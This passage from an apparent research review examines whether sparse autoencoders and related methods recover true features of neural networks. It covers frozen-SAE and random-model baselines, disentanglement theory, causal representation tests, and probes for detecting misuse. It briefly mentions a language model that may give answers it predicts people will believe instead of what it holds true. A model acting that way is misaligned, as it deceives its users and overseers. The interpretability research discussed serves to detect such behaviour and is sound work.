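A network might also do something without having a feature for it. For example, a model could flatter its users because of many separate tendencies, such as agreeing readily and softening criticism, without any direction that represents flattery. A complete list of its features would then leave out flattery, the behavior we most wanted to know about.

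Features may still be real. Smith and colleagues say that SAEs find far more structure than expected by chance, and a network might represent some concepts as clear directions and handle others differently. But there may be no single complete list of features. If there isn't, the only guarantee that makes sense for real networks is the weaker one, that training runs will agree.

### SAEs with random parts

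If the usual measures showed whether an SAE had learned real features, an SAE that was unable to learn them should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by holding parts of an SAE at or near random values during training. They made three kinds of "frozen" SAE:

- In one, the atoms were random directions that never changed.
- In another, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
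- In the last, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, but the atoms and the thresholds for activating them could change.

In their headline comparison, frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the frozen scores come from different SAEs, each chosen because it did best on that measure. The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active atoms per input.

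| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No frozen SAE did as well as the trained one on every test. For instance, the random atoms that did well at probing were poor at editing. Korznikov and colleagues also drew these atoms to match the variances and covariances of real activations, so they were not completely random.

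The trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, which covered two language models and two SAE designs. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so some real differences may have been too small to detect.

The probing results are still a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as proof of recovery. A dictionary with 73,728 atoms has many chances to include one that tracks a given concept. Picking the best atom for each concept then makes the dictionary appear to contain that concept.

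Some of the editing comparisons provide little evidence because even the trained SAEs barely worked. On Llama 3 8B, a trained SAE scored 0.53. One frozen SAE scored 0.49, even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing. We would expect that score if an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The Gemma result in the table, where the trained and frozen SAEs both scored above 0.7, is much stronger evidence.

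The atoms that had to stay near their random starts account for the editing result. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any of these atoms being able to line up with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But an atom can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every other direction, so each atom could move considerably towards almost any feature. Without such movement, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it.

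These SAEs could therefore have learned blurred versions of real features, but that can't fully explain their scores. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, an atom could reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64, small drops for such a severe restriction.

The interpretability result has a similar limitation. The score depends on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines, and the SAEs with frozen atoms still had trained encoders. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of the atoms scored above 0.7. Learning did seem to matter for interpretability, but mainly in the encoder.

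### Measures against known features

Synthetic data allow a more direct test because researchers can compare an SAE's atoms with the features they built into the data. In the experiment described in the first section, all four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well but missed most of the true features. TopK found many more than the others. The most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000, so an SAE can miss thousands of rare features with little effect on its reconstruction error.

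Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs, each at two levels of sparsity, on synthetic data with correlated features. Ranking these eight SAEs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by recovery of the true features, except that two neighbours swapped places. But the absolute values were still misleading. One SAE explained 84 percent of the variance, though its best matches for the true features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.38. So reconstruction may sometimes help us choose between SAEs, even when we can't use it to judge whether the best one is any good.

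The SAE with those figures was a Matryoshka SAE, the design with the worst recovery at both levels of sparsity. Yet *SAEBench* found that design by far the best at separating concepts in real language models. Either the synthetic data differ from real activations in some important way, or high scores on those tests depend on something other than recovery.

TopK SAEs had better recovery on synthetic data, but on real activations frozen TopK SAEs were again competitive with trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the better recovery was an artefact of the synthetic data. This does not follow from their own argument, because if the measures cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, a close result on those measures cannot show that TopK failed to find those features.

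### SAEs trained on random networks

Another way to test the measures is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. A language model then described 100 atoms from each SAE and tried to use the descriptions to recognise the tokens that activated each atom.

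The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, though the trained version did better in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the measure was detecting something, but not something the model had learned.

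The likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network can preserve this structure. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz. If a layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The code z is unchanged, and only the dictionary differs. Real networks have non-linear steps as well as matrix multiplications, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps also produced sparse-looking outputs.

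An identifiability guarantee would not remove this problem. If W is invertible, WDz = WDz′ exactly when Dz = Dz′, so the new dictionary WD satisfies the spark condition whenever D does. A method could therefore recover the unique dictionary of a random layer, from which we would learn only about the text we fed into the layer.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones, which was whether each atom responded to a single token or to many. In trained models, atoms responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, most atoms continued to respond to one token or a few. A description of such an atom, such as "the word 'because'", can be accurate and score very well without showing anything about what the model has learned.

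Heap and colleagues argue that a high average interpretability score does not show that SAEs have found anything more in trained models than in untrained ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

### Weak measures or a different goal

One response to these results is that the measures are too weak and researchers need better ones. Korznikov and colleagues take this view, and they describe their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Another response is that a dictionary can be useful without recovering the true features. If nearly random atoms can make a model place Paris in Japan as well as trained ones can, perhaps it was a mistake to care about the true features.

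The measures are too weak to certify recovery. An SAE can score well on several of them even when its atoms are close to random or the network it describes is untrained.

But the results give little support to the claim that usefulness is independent of recovery. Researchers don't need an SAE to make a model say that Paris is in Japan. They use the task because they hope success at it will predict success at something more important. If a nearly random dictionary does equally well, the task was probably a poor predictor.

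The frozen SAEs are also a problem for the pragmatic case for SAEs, which requires a method to beat its alternatives. A frozen SAE is one of those alternatives, so if a trained SAE only matches it, we have no evidence that learning the atoms was worth the effort.

The harmful-intent experiment is better evidence that a tool can be useful without recovering anything. The linear probe worked almost perfectly without breaking the activations into features. We can be confident in it because there were 3,850 labelled prompts to test it on. Similarly, in the headline example, researchers could check each hypothesis against the headlines themselves.

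In both cases, the evidence of success came from outside the dictionary. But in Marks's example, where a model may be giving the answer it predicts people will believe, there are no labels to test against. We would have to trust that an atom's description is right and that the model uses that atom. An interpretability score of 0.9 would not be enough to justify that trust, because atoms from a random network can get similar scores.

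Two easy comparisons would make the measures more informative. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen SAEs alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure, and Heap and colleagues recommend comparing against a randomised model. A large gap in both comparisons would be reasonable evidence that the SAE and the model had each learned something, but it would not rule out another dictionary doing just as well.

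## Whether guarantees hold up when methods meet real data

Image researchers faced the choice between scores and guarantees several years earlier. Their goal was disentanglement, representing a picture by a few numbers that each track one factor, such as an object's position or colour. They usually trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each picture into a short code, and added a penalty to make the entries of the code independent. The training pictures were not labelled with the factors.

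### The impossibility theorem and what followed

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled factors without supervision can't succeed in general. If the factors are independent and can combine into a picture in any non-linear way, then infinitely many other sets of independent factors account for exactly the same pictures, and every factor in these sets depends on all the original ones.

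For example, a set of pictures might vary with two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can stretch each factor so that it follows a standard Gaussian distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the new factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. But a picture that had the factors (0.9, 0.9) now has (0.965, 0.5), and the pictures alone give us no reason to prefer the original factors.

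Comon's theorem avoids this problem by allowing only linear mixing. An SAE's decoder is also linear, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to SAEs directly. But Locatello and colleagues draw the more general lesson that a method needs assumptions that narrow down its possible answers, and the data must fit those assumptions, or the method will give a wrong answer.

Researchers trained more than 12,000 networks on seven image data sets with known factors, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start. Without labels, a researcher had no reliable way to identify the runs that scored well. Reconstruction error and similar scores didn't help, and settings chosen on one data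 set matched or beat a random choice on another only 59 percent of the time.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that better disentanglement let later classifiers learn from fewer examples, though they warned that few of their networks were well disentangled. They urged researchers to state their assumptions and to use extra information, such as the order of events in time or groups of related pictures. Some identifiability theorems using such information already existed, and many more followed, especially in causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causes behind a set of observations.

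### Three methods in a light tunnel

Researchers had mostly tested these newer methods on artificial data that satisfied the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a physical device, a long chamber with a light source at one end, two rotating polarisers, several sensors and a camera. Five settings determine what the camera records: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. Gamella and colleagues controlled these settings, so they knew the values the methods were supposed to recover.

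In this simple physical system, the polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, and reflections from their frames reveal the two angles separately. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the five settings with an R² of 0.976, meaning that its predictions explained 97.6% of the variance, so the images contain the information that the methods were supposed to find. Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that produces similar but noise-free images and sensor readings.

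Contrastive causal representation learning, from Buchholz and colleagues (2023), compares data from several environments, each with an intervention on a different factor. It assumes a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, and its implementation assumes that the same factors always produce the same image. Multiview learning, from Yao and colleagues (2024), uses different kinds of measurement that share some of their causes, such as an image and a reading from an angle sensor. CITRIS, from Lippe and colleagues (2022), learns from a sequence in which someone sometimes changes one factor and records which one. Its theory allows for noisy observations.

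| Method | What it should recover | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Every factor and the causal graph | Mean correlation 0.285, 7.6 errors in the graph | Mean correlation 0.891, 2 errors |
| Multiview | The factors that two views share, possibly mixed with each other | Colours but not angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | Each factor in its own group of variables | R² of 0.092 | R² of 0.120 |

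The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images, so its failure on the real ones probably comes from a violated assumption. The real light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the sensors add their own noise. Buchholz and colleagues' theory can in principle cover noise that is simply added to the image, but the noise in the tunnel is more complicated, partly because its relative strength depends on the polarisers.

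However, violated assumptions don't explain all the results. The multiview method recovered the colours from the images and light sensors, even though its theorem assumes that different colours don't give similar sensor readings, and they can. It failed to recover the angles from the images and angle sensors, where this assumption held and each sensor reading was almost identical to the angle. The same image encoder could represent the angles, since it reached an R² of 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained it with labels, but the method's own training didn't produce this result. Noise can't be the main reason, because the method also failed on the simulated data.

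The theorems assume unlimited data, while the first two methods had 60,000 observations and CITRIS trained on 80,000 time steps. Gamella and colleagues can't rule out that this was too little data, or that they chose poor network designs, although they used the original code, reproduced earlier results, consulted some of the methods' inventors and tried many settings. They left out a step that CITRIS's inventors had used to choose between training runs, because it requires knowing the true factors. Small details also mattered a lot. For instance, the contrastive method failed if the noise in the causal model did not have a mean of zero.

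These results don't contradict the theorems, but they are much worse than someone who had read only the theorems would have expected, even though the test was easy. Gamella and colleagues later corrected their paper after discussions with Locatello and others, mainly to make clear that different settings do produce different images. The test was also small in scale. Among the earlier benchmarks compared in *CausalVerse* (2025), none with a stated number of hidden variables had more than ten, whereas SAEs have thousands of atoms.

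### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Even when the true factors are known, a test is unreliable if its score is misleading. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of their study, Locatello and colleagues noted that disentanglement metrics do not always agree. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues worked out when the common metrics give misleading scores in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026). They constructed codes directly from known factors, without training a model, so any misleading score had to come from the metric.

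They concentrated on three metrics. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each factor with one entry of the code and averages the correlations. Song and colleagues used a version that compares the directions of atoms instead. R² measures how well a model can predict the factors from the whole code. DCI-D measures whether each entry is useful for predicting only one factor.

The mean correlation coefficient can be far too high when the factors are correlated. Suppose that one entry of the code is z₁ + ½z₂ and the other is ½z₁ + z₂. If the factors are uncorrelated and equally variable, the score is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the score rises to 0.99, although the code mixes them exactly as before. DCI-D can instead be far too low, falling almost to zero for a mixed code that contains all the information about the factors.

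The mean correlation coefficient also doesn't penalize missing factors. A code that captures one of ten factors perfectly and none of the others scores 1. Its R² would be about 0.1 if the factors were independent, but R² can't distinguish a code that separates the factors from one that mixes them linearly.

Metrics are also less reliable when codes have more entries than factors, as SAE codes normally do. For one kind of linearly mixed code, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 entries per factor to about 0.80 with ten, so lengthening the code was enough to make it seem better separated. The mean correlation coefficient fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 when each factor was spread over more entries, even though all the factors were still recoverable.

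Finally, pure noise can score well when samples are few. In one test, a random code had a mean correlation of 0.83. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend distrusting this metric whenever the number of entries in the code, m, is more than a tenth of the number of samples, n. That rule seems too strict for large codes. By their own approximation, a random code scores roughly √(2 ln m / n), which is only about 0.20 for 4,096 entries and 400 samples, so a score of 0.9 would still be well above chance. They also recommend calculating the score of a random code of the same size, which is easy and makes the rule of thumb unnecessary.

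They found 62 papers on causal representation learning and non-linear ICA from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient, nine on R² and two on DCI. The proofs in these papers don't depend on the scores, but the evidence that the trained methods achieved what the proofs guarantee is in doubt. If a theorem allows correlated factors and researchers test the method on such factors, a high mean correlation could come from correlations in the data. The contrastive method's 0.891 on simulated images may be slightly inflated because the factors in that test were correlated. Its 0.285 on real images is clearly a failure either way.

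### Which assumptions researchers can check

People who favour guarantees can accept these results. In their paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi and colleagues argue that with a guarantee, researchers know which assumption to verify and what failure to expect if it is false. Researchers can then rule out some failures before deployment instead of explaining them afterwards.

The light tunnel partly supports this argument, since the contrastive method failed where one of its stated assumptions was false. But Gamella and colleagues needed a simulator and the true factors to find that out. Nobody has a list of true features for a language model, and success on artificial data may not carry over to real data. For example, runs of the identifiable SAE agreed with each other on artificial activations but much less on Pythia's. The argument therefore depends on how much we can learn about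 the assumptions from activations alone.

Independence is the easiest assumption to refute. If the data were a linear mixture of independent sources, ICA should return independent components. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, tested this for embeddings using higher-order correlations, which can show, for example, that two uncorrelated components tend to be large for the same words. They found that some components were still dependent, and that strongly dependent ones were closely related in meaning. The same test is less conclusive for an SAE, because two atoms may be active together only because the SAE has split one feature in two.

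*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examines dependence between tokens. An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, which is statistically equivalent to assuming that different tokens' codes are independent. In two language models, however, the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's activation. Some of that would happen by chance, since 500 vectors span a large part of activation space, but the correlations also changed systematically over the course of a text. This dependence clearly conflicts with the assumption behind the loss. It does not violate Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which requires varied codes but not independent tokens, so whether it undermines a guarantee depends on what that guarantee assumes.

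Sparsity is harder to check, because counting the active features requires knowing what the features are, but researchers can test related claims. Lubana and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions that activations occupy at each position in a text and found that it grows steadily. This suggests that later tokens need more features, whereas a TopK SAE gives every token the same number, k. They also made the kind of specific prediction that Joshi and colleagues have in mind, proving that if k is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally, even very similar activations can end up with different sets of active atoms.

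*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes low coherence, the limit on overlap between atoms discussed earlier, in its formal definition of the linear picture. We can easily calculate the overlaps in a learned dictionary, but the theorem is about the true dictionary. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the sparsity and incoherence assumptions hold, but it checks them on an SAE's dictionary and codes, which it uses as a stand-in for the true ones because their reconstruction error is low. This is close to circular, because a TopK SAE produces sparse codes whether or not the true codes are sparse. Low reconstruction error doesn't solve the problem, since Korznikov and colleagues' experiments showed that good reconstruction can coexist with poor recovery.

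We can sometimes rule out a coherence condition without training anything, because Welch's bounds, which *Superposition Without Interference* explains, set a minimum for the overlap among atoms when there are more atoms than dimensions. The earlier coherence argument doesn't apply to Nelson and colleagues' SAEs because of a minimum of this kind, though their dictionaries might still be unique for another reason.

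We can partly check the assumption of sufficient variation by counting how often recognisable concepts, such as sentiment and topic, change separately. But we can't do this for concepts nobody has thought of. The strictest versions of the assumption, which require every possible group of features to occur, are almost certainly false for language.

### The geometry each SAE assumes

The design of an SAE can also build in unstated assumptions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derived such assumptions by working out which activations can switch on a given atom. In an ordinary SAE, these are all the activations on one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Whether a TopK atom is active also depends on the other atoms, so its active region can have a more complicated shape.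 But TopK suits concepts that differ in direction and all need the same number of atoms.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. They measured how well single atoms detected a cluster, using the F1 score, which is 1 if there are no misses or false alarms. The ordinary SAE reached 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but no more than about 0.5 for one that a line couldn't. They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose encoder measures an activation's distance from learned points and activates the atoms whose points are nearby. SpaDE reached 1 for both clusters.

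In another test, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80 percent of the variance in a cluster only once k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. Hindupur and colleagues found something similar in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where TopK needed different values of k for different parts of speech.

This failure can be diagnosed because the assumption predicts which concepts will have large errors and why. However, Hindupur and colleagues relied on labels that identified each activation's cluster or part of speech, and an average over all activations could have hidden the problem. An auditor could repeat the test for parts of speech or days of the week, but not for an unknown concept that the SAE couldn't represent.

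The results also don't show that SpaDE recovers true features. It assumes that distance separates concepts, which suits data made of clusters. The concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, whereas a cat and a car can appear in the same picture. The F1 results come from the best atoms for each concept, and nearly random dictionaries can do well when researchers select atoms this way. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of designing for a known geometry, not as the best SAE. Even a correct guarantee for one design would therefore provide little information about concepts whose geometry that design doesn't fit.

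### When an unverified theorem is still informative

A theorem whose conditions nobody has verified can still be useful if it shows what evidence would settle a question. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a uniqueness result that compares dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose a dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K active atoms, different sparse codes give clearly different activations, and the codes are sufficiently varied. Then no other dictionary that meets the same requirement on its codes can describe every activation with fewer than K active atoms, and any smaller one needs at least 2K for some activations.

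This helps with the earlier example of dates, where a network might have features for months and days or a separate feature for each date. If "March" and "14th" always have the same strengths when they occur together, a single atom for 14 March reconstructs the activations perfectly and is sparser than using two. If their strengths vary independently, the activations for that date spread over a plane, and one atom can't reconstruct them all. The theorem's full condition is unrealistic here, because it would also require dates with two months. But it suggests measuring whether the activations for one date lie along a line or fill a plane.

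A theorem can also yield predictions that data could refute. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, SAEs with the right sparsity should recover the most common features first and keep them as the dictionary grows. In embeddings from two large models, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to about 131,000 atoms. They also predicted that a broad feature that disappears as an SAE grows should eventually return alongside its narrower versions. When they tested this on hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes, and recovery of some broad features worsened before it improved.

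The last prediction is the most impressive, because researchers commonly expect larger SAEs only to split features further. It also differs from what Dorrell's result would suggest, though Dorrell's result is for a penalty on absolute coefficients and Peng and colleagues' is for a limit on the number of active atoms. The evidence is still indirect, because SAEs of different sizes could share features by making the same errors, and the other 30 percent also need an explanation. But the predictions could have failed, so their success is some reason to take the theory seriously. Checking the conditions on an SAE's own output is much weaker evidence, because a wrong dictionary could easily pass.

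## Whether usefulness already depends on identifiability

A pragmatist can welcome a theorem that suggests good experiments without demanding one for every tool. Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends the pragmatist view that researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that pragmatists already depend on identification, whether or not they mention it.

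Their argument has three premises. First, success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Second, we can expect it to carry over only if our evidence rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Third, ruling out such explanations is identification.

### From proxy success to identification

Pragmatists can hardly deny that success on a proxy task has to carry over, since a proxy by definition stands in for another task. The exceptions are results that are useful immediately. When an SAE atom exposed the question marks in the harmful-intent data, the researchers could fix the data at once, and it didn't matter whether the atom would have been useful anywhere else.

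The claim about ruling out explanations is plausible if we read it modestly. If a detector of harmful prompts has passed its tests but might only be responding to question marks, we have no good reason to trust it on prompts with different punctuation, though it might still work on them by luck.

However, the evidence only has to make the bad explanations unlikely, and any number of good ones can remain. Suppose the detector adds up two coefficients, one for weapons and one for poisons. Another dictionary might replace these with their sum and their difference. A detector that uses only the sum would give the same answer as the first on every prompt, so its users don't need to know which dictionary is right.

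Joshi and colleagues support their argument by citing the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar texts, which they attribute to training data that did not determine which features should generalise. But in the harmful-intent experiment, an ordinary linear probe trained on the same prompts generalised almost perfectly without identifying any features. The atom that detected "living room" in English would also have failed on French texts even if the SAE had recovered it exactly. Identifying a feature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a probe to generalise. Generalisation also depends on how the new setting differs from the old one, which researchers in causal inference study as transportability.

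Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence excludes other values of it, so whether ruling out the bad explanations counts as identification depends on which quantity we are trying to identify. Their conclusion follows if the quantity is the detector's error rate in deployment, but then it only means that a useful tool has to generalise, which no pragmatist denies. Applied to the set of features in a dictionary, the conclusion is controversial, but it doesn't follow, because many dictionaries can produce the same error rate.

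### What tests can support

We can often learn how reliable a tool is without knowing how it works. Suppose we draw 3,000 prompts at random from those a deployed model receives, and a detector classifies all of them correctly. If its true error rate were 0.1 percent or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The calculation is the same whether the detector responds to one feature or a mixture of hundreds.

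A random sample only provides evidence about prompts like those in it, so developers also test under other conditions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes that detect misuse related to cyberattacks. The tests included long prompts, conversations with several turns and attackers who adapted to the probes. Existing probes struggled when inputs were much longer than those in training. New architectures solved that problem, but broad generalisation also required more diverse training data. Neither improvement required a unique set of features, and the findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

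Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing helps establish reliability. They also acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their own framework predicts failures in advance.

Testing has limits that pragmatists should take seriously. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) recommends stress tests, which check how a model behaves on specially designed inputs, and notes that they have often exposed failures to generalise. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes how to train several models that perform about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It also warns that a high score on unfamiliar data may be accidental. A detector that has passed several kinds of stress test could still fail another kind that nobody thought of.

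Rare failures are hard to rule out by sampling. To show with the same confidence that a detector fails less than once in a million prompts, we would need about three million labelled prompts with no failures. Some questions have no labelled examples, such as Marks's question of whether a model is giving the answer it believes.

An identifiability theorem would not automatically fill these gaps, because its assumptions can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. It could help if we had independent reasons to think the assumptions still hold where we can't test the tool itself.

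### How much identification a task needs

Elsewhere in their paper, Joshi and colleagues take a position closer to the pragmatists'. They don't assume that a network has a true list of features, and they think what we can identify depends on how we can interact with the network. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised. We can't tell which is which by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Someone building a compass needs to know which one is magnetised, but someone using the filings as ballast doesn't.

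They propose that different tasks similarly require different equivalence classes:

| Task | Equivalence class | What can stay undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | Affine | Any invertible linear remixing, plus a constant shift |
| Steering | Blockwise | The axes within each concept's own subspace |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Elementwise | The order and scale of single features |

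Joshi and colleagues mention speech and music as two meanings that a remixing could blend. To see what this would do to each task, put speech at (1, 0) and music at (0, 1), and turn the axes by 45 degrees. An activation with an amount s of speech and m of music then has the coordinates

u₁ = (s + m)/√2 and u₂ = (s − m)/√2

so pure speech is at (0.71, 0.71) and pure music at (0.71, −0.71).

A linear probe for speech has the weights (1, 0) in the old axes. If we turn its weights too, they become (0.71, 0.71), and the output is 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂, which is s again. The same works for any invertible matrix M and shift t. If the new coordinates are y = Mx + t, then a probe with weights w and constant c satisfies

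w·x + c = w′·y + (c − w′·t), where w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw

The outputs match for every activation. The original activation is one of these equivalent representations, so a linear probe doesn't need a dictionary.

This is true only if the probe can use every coordinate. In the old axes, the first coordinate alone is enough to detect speech. In the turned axes, neither coordinate is enough by itself, because u₁ is the same for speech as for music, and u₂ is zero both for speech with music and for silence. Sparse probing, which reads only one atom or a few, therefore depends on the choice of axes even though it is a form of classification.

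Editing depends on the axes too. If we delete u₂ from pure speech, we are left with (0.71, 0) in the turned axes, which is (0.5, 0.5) in the old ones. Half of the speech is gone, and music has appeared. Deleting both u₁ and u₂ has the same effect as deleting both original coordinates. So we can remove all sound if we know only the right plane, but to remove speech and keep music, we have to separate the two.

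Steering with a fixed vector may require even less. If later layers ignore some direction, we can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for changes small enough that the output responds linearly. Their proof requires the ignored direction to be the same for every prompt, which is a substantial condition. They also steered two language models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors. On average, this changed the measured traits by only about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other.

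That is weak evidence, because one random direction among thousands is unlikely to matter much. In a more striking comparison, two methods of finding a sentiment vector for Llama-3.1-8B produced vectors with a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with them produced texts that differed in sentiment by only 0.19 standard deviations. But the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect on sentiment, so the comparison is informative only where steering clearly worked.

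Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how much SAEs identify in practice. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science) and ran them through two small language models. Simple classifiers could recover all four concepts almost perfectly from the SAEs' codes, so the SAEs identified the concepts up to a linear transformation. But the SAEs did not identify each concept individually, since it generally took about ten features to capture one fully.

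Steering the best feature for one concept often changed several others, even though most features responded to only one concept. A feature can track a single concept while later layers use it for more than one purpose, so identifying a concept's representation may not be enough to steer that concept alone. Joshi and colleagues leave open which equivalence classes are sufficient in practice.

Mueller and colleagues found these side effects by ordinary testing, but only because they measured four concepts instead of one. In the speech example, someone who deleted u₂ and measured only speech would see it fall by half and might call the edit a partial success. They would have to measure music too to learn what had gone wrong. Nobody can measure every concept, so identification would be most valuable for side effects nobody thought to check, provided there was also evidence about how later layers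 use the features.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A pragmatist can avoid many of these problems by claiming no more than the tests have shown. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers do this. They sorted both the methods and the wording of the claims into three levels. Association means two things go together, as when a probe predicts a concept. Intervention means changing one thing changes another. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case, and this level also includes claims of necessity and uniqueness. They recorded a gap whenever the wording implied a higher level than the method could support. For example, researchers might replace part of a model's activation, see the output change, and report that they have found "the circuit" for a behaviour.

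Excluding one claim that had no suitable method to classify, 53.5 percent of the remaining 185 had a gap (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 63 percent). The gap was usually one level, but two levels for 12.4 percent of the claims. Papers on circuit discovery had an average gap rate of 64 percent, compared with 35 percent for applied papers. Joshi and colleagues single out the work on Gemini's probes as a good example of matching claims to evidence.

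These figures are rough. The papers were not a formal random sample, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations under human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16 percent of cases, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper. When seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, classified all the claims again with fixed instructions, their gap rates ranged from 34 to 66 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell to 41.9 percent. The models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, just below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

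The coding is also strict. It treats "may encode" like "encodes", and it counts "the circuit" in an abstract as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper later says other circuits may exist. Excusing the 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional phrases like these lowers the rate to 47 percent.

A more serious problem is that the coding rules treat "encodes" as counterfactual, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats it as associational. A paper that trained a probe and reported that the model "encodes" a concept would have a gap of two levels under the coding rules and none under the checklist. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how we read a few common verbs. Joshi and colleagues say the rate is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and they attribute it to the field's lack of an agreed vocabulary.

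### Many explanations for one network

A circuit here is a part of a network that can produce some behaviour by itself. Calling one "the circuit" for a behaviour would be harmless if there were usually only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the possible circuits and check how many passed the field's usual tests. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

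They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", the neuron computes OR, but if we count only 2, it computes AND. The interpretation also has to fit the neurons that come next, which rules out some combinations but evidently leaves many.

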